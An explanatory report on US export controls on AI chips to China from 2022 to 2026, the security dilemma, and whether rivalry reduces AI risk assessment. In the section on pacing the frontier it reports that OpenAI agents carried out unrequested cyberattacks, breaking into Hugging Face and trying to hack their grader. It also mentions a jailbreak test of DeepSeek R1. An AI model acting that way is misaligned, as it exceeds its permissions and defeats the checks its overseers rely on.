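# US–China competition over AI chips and its effect on the assessment of AI risk

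## AI chips, the US controls on them, and the security dilemma

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and developers in both countries depend on AI chips. These are processors built for training and running AI models, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series from China's Huawei. American companies design the best AI chips, and since 2022 the US government has limited China's supply through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a license for it. Officials in Washington fear what the Chinese state, especially its military, could do with a lead in AI, and officials in Beijing have similar fears about the United States. Some researchers argue that this mutual fear makes AI itself more dangerous because it pushes developers to move ahead without adequately checking whether their systems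 are safe. Others think that falling behind is the greater danger.

### Why AI needs so many chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it with a program that runs through trillions of words of text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or used in it.

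A rough sum shows the scale. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that year, can theoretically perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train Meta's model. Meta used up to 16,384 of them, which cuts the time to a little over two months. The largest clusters have since passed 100,000 chips. Demand for chips continues after training because they must repeatedly read the model's parameters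 from memory as it produces text for millions of users at once.

Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them but relies on TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them, as do its main competitors. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds these machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside it so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. In China, Huawei designs the leading AI chips and SMIC manufactures them without extreme-ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell any there.

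This concentration makes export controls powerful, because a government that can influence one company can close off a whole stage of production. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC's plants rely on American tools and software, so a chip that has never been in the United States can still require a US license.

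### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the first general chip rules on October 7, 2022. They limited China's access to advanced chips, its work on supercomputers and its ability to manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). A chip needed a license if it exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 had already needed a license for export to China since August 26, when the government notified the company directly. The official reason for the rules was military, and the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022)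 described the targets as high-end chips "used in military applications."

Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could comply by staying below one. It sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the forbidden A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that loophole with new rules that would "focus on computing power only," according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. A second measure divides TPP by the chip's area, which stops a seller from bundling many small, dense chips that each pass on their own. The bureau again gave a military reason. The subtitle of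 its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) refers to risks from "PRC Military Modernization" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

The next package, issued on December 2, 2024, covered earlier stages of chip production. It restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the control list, and put 140 organizations on the Entity List, which names parties that exporters need a license to supply. The bureau said it aimed to impair China's ability to make advanced semiconductors for weapons and for AI with military uses.

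Earlier rules had concentrated on China and other countries that Washington distrusts. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on quantity for most other countries. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it also placed the first control on model weights, a finished model's trained parameters, but only for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's declared purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to let buyers who accept safety and security conditions have the best American models and chips.

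Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, saying that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the countries placed in its second tier. This left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. Since November 2023, for example, they had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and the bureau confirmed only in 2026 that the requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

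Policy on individual chips changed direction twice in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with a TPP just under one of the 2023 thresholds. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer, and sales stopped. In July the government promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade agreement on rare-earth minerals and argued that sales would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology.

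On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. He presented the decision as good for American jobs and compatible with national security. Under the formal rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026, the bureau reviews each license application individually instead of presuming it will deny it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify that American buyers have enough supply, check who their customers are, and guard against remote use by others, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule also caps the volume of sales to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the cap as 50% of the volume of the same chip sold in the United States.

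Nvidia's published specifications allow a comparison of these chips on the government's own scale.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | License required from August 2022, by direct notice to Nvidia; under the general rule from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free of the 2022 rule because of its slower links; license required from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Below the 2023 thresholds; license required from April 2025, sales allowed again from July 2025 |
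| H200 | 15,832 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 (Nvidia's Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, the chip whose sale the government had stopped eight months before Trump's announcement.

These rules all governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that addresses this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP,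 counted across all the data centers an operator has linked together. That is about 760 H200s, less than a twentieth of the number of comparable chips Meta used for Llama 3.1, so the rule covers clusters far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Data centers that already supply this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there might divert them, but it exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the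 existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Unusually, the release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Lutnick, whose department issued the rule, reportedly had reservations about it.

### The chip measures before Congress

Three further measures are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so it is useful for passing proposals that might fail alone. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China (MacCarthy, 2026, *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*).

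Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. The bill borrowed from the way Congress reviews arms sales and covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee approved it the next month. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it by calling advanced AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

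By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put all three measures into the defense bill. Beijing denounced the step as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) discusses the November rule on remote access.

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included all three measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. The article's details of the bill come from Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden. He said the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips.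 The MATCH Act has been softened but would still ban the use of US technology in several important chipmaking tools that companies may now export to China.

None of this is law yet, because both chambers must still pass the bill and the president must sign it. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The three measures of 2026 have advanced further, since they are already in the text that the House will vote on.

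### The security dilemma

Since 2022, officials have justified the controls mostly by citing concerns about who holds the computing power and what a hostile government might do with it. Such fears can lead states to arm even when none wants a war. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each gathers power to be safe from attack. Its neighbors cannot be sure that the power is only for defense, so they gather more of their own, and the first state ends up no safer.

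Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage, since a state that can easily hold its ground has less to fear from a neighbor's army. The second is whether weapons for defense look different from weapons for attack. If they do, a state can make itself safer without alarming anyone. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

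In an earlier book, published in 1976, Jervis described two models of a rival state. In the spiral model, the rival acts from fear. Threats confirm its fear and lead it to arm further, while reassurance can calm it. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to gain at others' expense, sees concessions as weakness, and stops only when it meets a credible threat. A frightened state and an ambitious one may build the same weapons, so an observer can easily choose the wrong model. Treating a frightened rival as an aggressor starts an unnecessary arms race, while treating an aggressor as merely frightened invites an attack.

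The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how hard the choice is. In 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Parliament paid for eight new ships in a single year. Germany had nine by the spring of 1912. Under the spiral model, Britain took fright at a bad estimate and gave Germany a reason to build. But Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German program, had planned the fleet from the start to put pressure on Britain, which fits the deterrence model. Historians still disagree about which account is more accurate.

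### What each side fears, and the claim to be tested

The usual measure of the AI contest between the US and China is the lead, which is how far one country's best models are ahead of the other's, generally in months. A lead of a few months would matter little in an ordinary technology, but it matters in AI because of what many people in the field expect to come next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although the US government has lately used the word much more loosely. In its November release, the Commerce Department called AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips." The first country to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, if it could use the technology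 to improve its weapons, economy and next AI systems faster than anyone else could follow. A government that thinks this is possible has a strong reason to fear coming second.

It also has a reason to fear being the first to build a system that it does not understand. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and can no longer be stopped or corrected. In the naval race, building battleships could provoke a war, but the ships could not act on their own against the navy that built them. If loss of control is a real possibility, part of the danger comes from the developer's own system, and beating the rival does not reduce it.

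Safety effort is the time, money and delay a developer accepts to make an AI system less likely to cause a disaster. It starts with risk assessment, which is testing and analysis, before and after release, of the harm the system could do. Assessment is slow, and its results may justify further delay, so a developer who believes a rival is close behind has a motive to shorten it. Governments face the same temptation when they decide what tests to require.

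The claim is that fear of a rival's advantage leads governments and firms to assess the risks of AI less than they otherwise would. Such fear may give them a motive, but a motive is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. AI companies also compete with others in their own country, and a laboratory in San Francisco may cut a test short because of a competitor across the city rather than one in China. Fear could even have the opposite effect, if a government worried about foreign AI pays for better tests of all AI. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show that fear of the other country reduced risk assessment more than ordinary commercial pressure alone would have.

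## The case for keeping China short of chips

Many people who want to deny China AI chips agree that a close race would make AI more dangerous, so they want to widen the US lead. A developer with a two-month lead has little time for tests, but with a two-year lead it can wait for the results and act on them. On this view, export controls keep chips out of Chinese weapons and also protect the time developers need to assess risks.

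Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the fullest recent statement of this view in May 2026, in a paper titled *2028*. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the US government closes the gaps in its chip controls, and American models hold a wide lead by 2028. In the other, it leaves the gaps open, and Chinese developers nearly catch up.

### From chips to a lead

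Anthropic's first argument is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, which has limited how repressive they could be, but powerful AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, a region of western China where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale, security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Anthropic expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive, and points out that China has already exported surveillance technology to other autocratic governments.

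AI could also shift the military balance quickly. A warship takes years to build, but Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a model's new abilities within weeks. Its strongest example is its own model Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and link several of them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The example shows that a lead of a few months can matter. It is weaker evidence that a lead would change the balance of power permanently, because it concerns only one kind of attack and defenders can repair the flaws once they know of them.

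Chinese developers have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but Anthropic thinks a lack of compute holds them back. It disputes some observers' expectation that scarcity will force these developers to find cleverer methods, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which also use chips. A company with more chips can try more ideas, and each idea that works makes all of its chips more productive. As AI models do more of the research themselves, a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers. An advantage in compute should therefore compound.

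Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already responded to the argument from scarcity after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. Some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. According to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances “Expected”*, Amodei said that the model's efficiency fitted the usual fall in AI costs and that DeepSeek had obtained tens of thousands of advanced chips before the rules tightened.

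Chips are also easier to withhold than the other things AI needs. Officials can count them, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can email an algorithm abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance," the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling its computing power.

Anthropic credits the controls with much of the American advantage in compute, and cites Chinese executives who blame the controls for their shortage of chips. Critics worry that the same shortage pushes China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in one years before the 2022 controls, under plans such as Made in China 2025. So the controls did not start that effort, though they could still have intensified it.

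Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite the controls, and Anthropic blames leaks. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, a route that the November 2026 rule now addresses. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs from American models.

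This explanation makes the case for controls hard to refute, since a wide gap would count as evidence that they work and a narrow one counts as evidence that they need tightening. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma, partly for an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The prosecutions are good evidence of smuggling, but they don't establish how much further behind Chinese models would be without it.

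Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more and thinks closing the leaks might "lock in a 12-24 month lead." An American model released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12-24 month estimate, so it is best read as the company's judgment.

### Why a wide lead might serve safety

Anthropic expects that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them prudently. It adds that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic is one of the strongest supporters of chip controls, but it accepts the central claim of the controls' critics, that fear of a rival can crowd out safety effort.

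The evidence in that passage mostly concerns Chinese developers' safety record. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, which used a common trick for getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are a reason to prefer that American developers stay ahead, but they do not show that a narrow gap makes anyone test less. For that claim, Anthropic relies on what companies and governments would plausibly do.

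Anthropic also believes that a large lead would help the United States engage China on safety, because a country far ahead has more to bargain with. China, however, may see less reason to bargain. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. Salib predicts in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

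The idea that a country can use a lead in AI to improve safety goes back at least to *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that automated researchers might then compress a decade of progress into a year, which could give the first country to reach AGI a decisive strategic advantage. With a lead of only two months, he argued, the United States would rush through this period with no margin for safety. With two years, it could give up part of its lead to do extra work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Aschenbrenner did not rely on chip controls to produce the lead. He thought China might make up for worse chips by building more of them and more power stations, and his most urgent demand was that American companies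 stop spies from stealing their models and research secrets.

Amodei gave chips a larger role in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries might prefer accepting the bargain to holding out. In this version, the lead served mainly to protect democracy.

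Amodei connected the lead to caution more directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies held back. But denying those countries chips for a few years, he argued, would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He said China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and he thought the most important period of AI development would probably fall within those years.

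### Slowing down within the lead

By September Amodei wanted democracies to start using the buffer to slow AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A group of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, breaking into the AI company Hugging Face and trying to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such behavior, but he now believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

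His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that democracies could slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allowed, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He feared that those projects might then lose control of their AI systems or, if they kept control, use them to dominate democracies by force. In the same essay, he therefore asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down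 on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Chip controls complement slower development under this ceiling, because democracies could use each month the controls add to the lead for safety. The year or two that Amodei hoped to gain is about as long as the lead Anthropic hoped to lock in, and considerably longer than the several months it thought the United States had in May. Under his own rule, democracies could not slow down as much as he wanted without either a wider lead or an agreement with China.

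Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers impossible and undesirable, and still wants to maintain export controls. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

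Suppose American developers had to go through the waiting period twice a year and lost all of that time, while Chinese developers never waited and otherwise advanced at the same speed. By a rough estimate, the American lead would shrink by four to six months each year. A six-month lead would last 12 to 18 months, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would last two to six years. The actual loss should be smaller, because American developers could continue other research while they waited.

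### Haste and restraint together

These texts urge the United States both to move quickly and to show restraint, often within a few pages. Anthropic's May paper warns of the dangers of a neck-and-neck race and then asks policymakers to speed up the adoption of AI. In its preferred future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the United States has not given up much of that lead for the sake of caution. Its three policy requests are to close the gaps in chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, and none would require American developers to run safety tests.

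In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds a deeper contradiction in the September essay. Amodei warns there that AI may escape human control, a danger that beating a rival does not reduce, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever state builds it. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's conduct as well as its reasoning. The company tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, which gives competitors a reason to race too. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

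The best reply is that a lead makes restraint possible. A government that believes its rival is a month behind will hardly order a three-month wait, but it might if the rival were a year behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the more important American advantage is in compute, about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. A country that pauses for a few months uses up a lead of that length, but it keeps its chips and can use them to speed up again. Parrack estimates that a top American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because running twice as many experiments does not double progress. Even so, such a company could devote part of its compute to safety and security and still keep up.

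Parrack also doubts that rushing saves much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Aschenbrenner had warned that without such protection, a rival could erase the lead overnight.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, because a country can try to stay ahead and still develop AI more slowly than it could. It answers Bauschard's point about control only if someone uses the lead for safety work, and chip controls cannot make anyone do that. Amodei's proposed legislation would have to require it, but that legislation is still an outline, while the United States has been enforcing chip controls since 2022.

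Anthropic also has money at stake. Its Chinese competitors sell cheaper models, and chips that Nvidia does not sell to them are available to American buyers, including Anthropic. Rules against distillation would protect its main product. Shultz argues that distillation, as Amodei describes it, is more a commercial problem than a threat to national security. A company in first place has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November.

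The argument may still be right, and Aschenbrenner argued for a lead without having Anthropic's products to protect. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what the company does against that interest. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei says the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he has proposed for the whole industry.

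## The case for selling chips to China and regulating lightly

The people who want to sell AI chips to China also want the United States to win, but they think the winner will be the country whose technology everyone else builds on, and they expect the contest to take many years. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar in 2025, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that criticizes the idea of a race. A technology stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on, from the chips and the software that programs them to the models and applications. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, shares this view, as do Nvidia and much of the Trump administration. Most of them also think the government should put few rules on American AI companies.

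### A contest without a finish line

The case starts with the claim that AGI is not close. Transformer reports that Krishnan regards the idea of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events have "effectively proven wrong." In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a leap, Sacks argued that if AI were about to improve itself rapidly, one company should have been pulling away from the others. Instead, the leading models got similar scores on standard tests, and the companies kept overtaking one another.

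If Sacks is right, no country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A six-month lead would mean six months of better products, as in any other industry. The advantage would last only if customers and programmers got used to one country's technology and found it hard to switch.

History offers some support for selling chips to China. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues that Britain and later the United States rose more because they spread general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, through their whole economies than because they invented them first. But Ding is mainly concerned with adoption at home. A rival that buys American chips can spread AI through its own economy too, so this history does not show that the seller gains an advantage over the buyer.

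### How chip sales might bring influence

Nvidia's hold on its customers depends heavily on software. Programmers write code for its chips using CUDA, a platform with a large library of ready-made routines that engineers have tuned over almost two decades. A team that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite some of its code and deal with unfamiliar faults, so most teams would rather stay with Nvidia. The more teams stay, the more engineers learn CUDA and improve it.

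Export controls interrupt this cycle in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that the country has about half of the world's AI researchers, and he said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of its market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei can spend the revenue from that market on better chips, and Chinese programmers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's software work. Eventually Huawei could offer the rest of the world a cheap, well-tested alternative.

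The administration's answer was to sell China older chips. This works only if a chip is good enough that Chinese developers prefer it to Huawei's, but not so good that they catch up with American companies. When the government let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In December Trump approved the H200, which Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described as Nvidia's second-most advanced. Officials reportedly saw little added risk because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. By that logic, the United States must sell China better chips each time Huawei improves its own.

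### The AI Action Plan

The administration's America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, discouraging state AI laws, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. It also promotes open models, which anyone can download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that the plan credits such models with "geostrategic value." A foreign company that builds its products on a free American model has adopted one layer of the American AI stack.

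The plan recommends exporting complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards, but only to allies and partners. It treats keeping advanced compute from adversaries as a matter of national security and recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls, possibly with technology that reveals a chip's location. It therefore gives little support to the H200 decision five months later. The case for selling to China comes from what officials and Nvidia have said elsewhere.

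The plan also includes risk assessment. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, but does not propose making the tests compulsory.

### Selling abroad and regulating lightly at home

The case for light regulation is that American rules slow American companies down and cost them money, while Chinese companies don't have to follow those rules. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

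A person can support selling chips to China without supporting light regulation, or the reverse. The Action Plan calls for few rules at home but tight controls on chips. Mark MacCarthy favors looser chip controls, but he and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to share their methods for testing models before release. Huang has argued for both chip sales and light regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accuses him of lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and pushing for federal law to override state AI laws.

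The two claims are also harder to combine than their supporters suggest. The case for selling chips depends on the competition being a long one for customers, in which a few months make little difference. Then a few weeks of safety tests before each release would hardly lose the market, and foreign buyers might prefer a tested product. The case against regulation is most persuasive in a close race, when every month matters, but in that race it makes little sense to sell chips to the other side.

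Supporters can answer that the main burden of regulation is years of uncertainty and paperwork, especially if 50 states write different rules. That is a reasonable objection to differing state laws, but a much weaker one against a single federal testing requirement.

### If AGI is near

The case for selling chips is weakest if Krishnan and Sacks are wrong about AGI, and their position looks less secure than it did in August 2025. Anthropic's Mythos is one reason, and a warning about encryption is another. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because AI advances had put current systems at risk. Neither shows that AGI is imminent, but both suggest that AI can threaten national security before AGI arrives.

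On June 12, 2026, the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander report that, as of July, it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. If the administration considers a model too dangerous to share, it has reason to worry about exporting chips that could train a similar one.

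Parrack's estimates, from the case for controls, imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relation held for whole countries, America's nine-to-one advantage in compute would let it do AI research about three times as fast as China. If chip sales doubled China's compute and left America's unchanged, the advantage would fall to 4.5 to one, and American research would be only about twice as fast.

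Supporters of sales can reply that people have predicted AGI too early before, and that the government can stop issuing licenses if the evidence changes. But it can't take back chips Nvidia has already delivered, and an H200 sold in 2026 may still be running in 2030. Anyone who approves the sale is therefore betting that AGI is several years away. The cap on sales volume, at half of American sales, is too loose to offer much protection.

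### If China declines to buy

The policy also depends on China being willing to buy the chips. MacCarthy argues that Chinese authorities would rather put up with weaker Huawei chips for a while than rely permanently on American ones, because Washington could use that dependence against them at any time. Washington's sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 supports that concern. Chinese companies have bought few H200s, and Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted to make its own.

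MacCarthy concludes that export controls are outdated because they only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. But if the Chinese government is itself turning Nvidia away, it is also protecting Huawei's market, and lifting the American controls would not reopen it. China's refusal therefore weakens both Huang's complaint about the controls and his hope that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent.

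A supporter might answer that Chinese companies want the chips even if their government doesn't. According to McGuire, Alibaba agreed to be the main customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. But Beijing can overrule its companies, so their demand gives Washington only limited influence.

The case for exporting to other countries is stronger. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia may not mind depending on American technology, but could choose Huawei if American chips are hard to get. The November 2026 rule makes some of these sales harder by requiring licenses for both countries.

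### Huang's resignation and the mood in Congress

On December 3, 2025, Huang met privately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, while technology executives were seeking permission for limited chip sales to China (Fortune, 2025). That month Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, out of the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, the committee questioned Huang in public for three hours about how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

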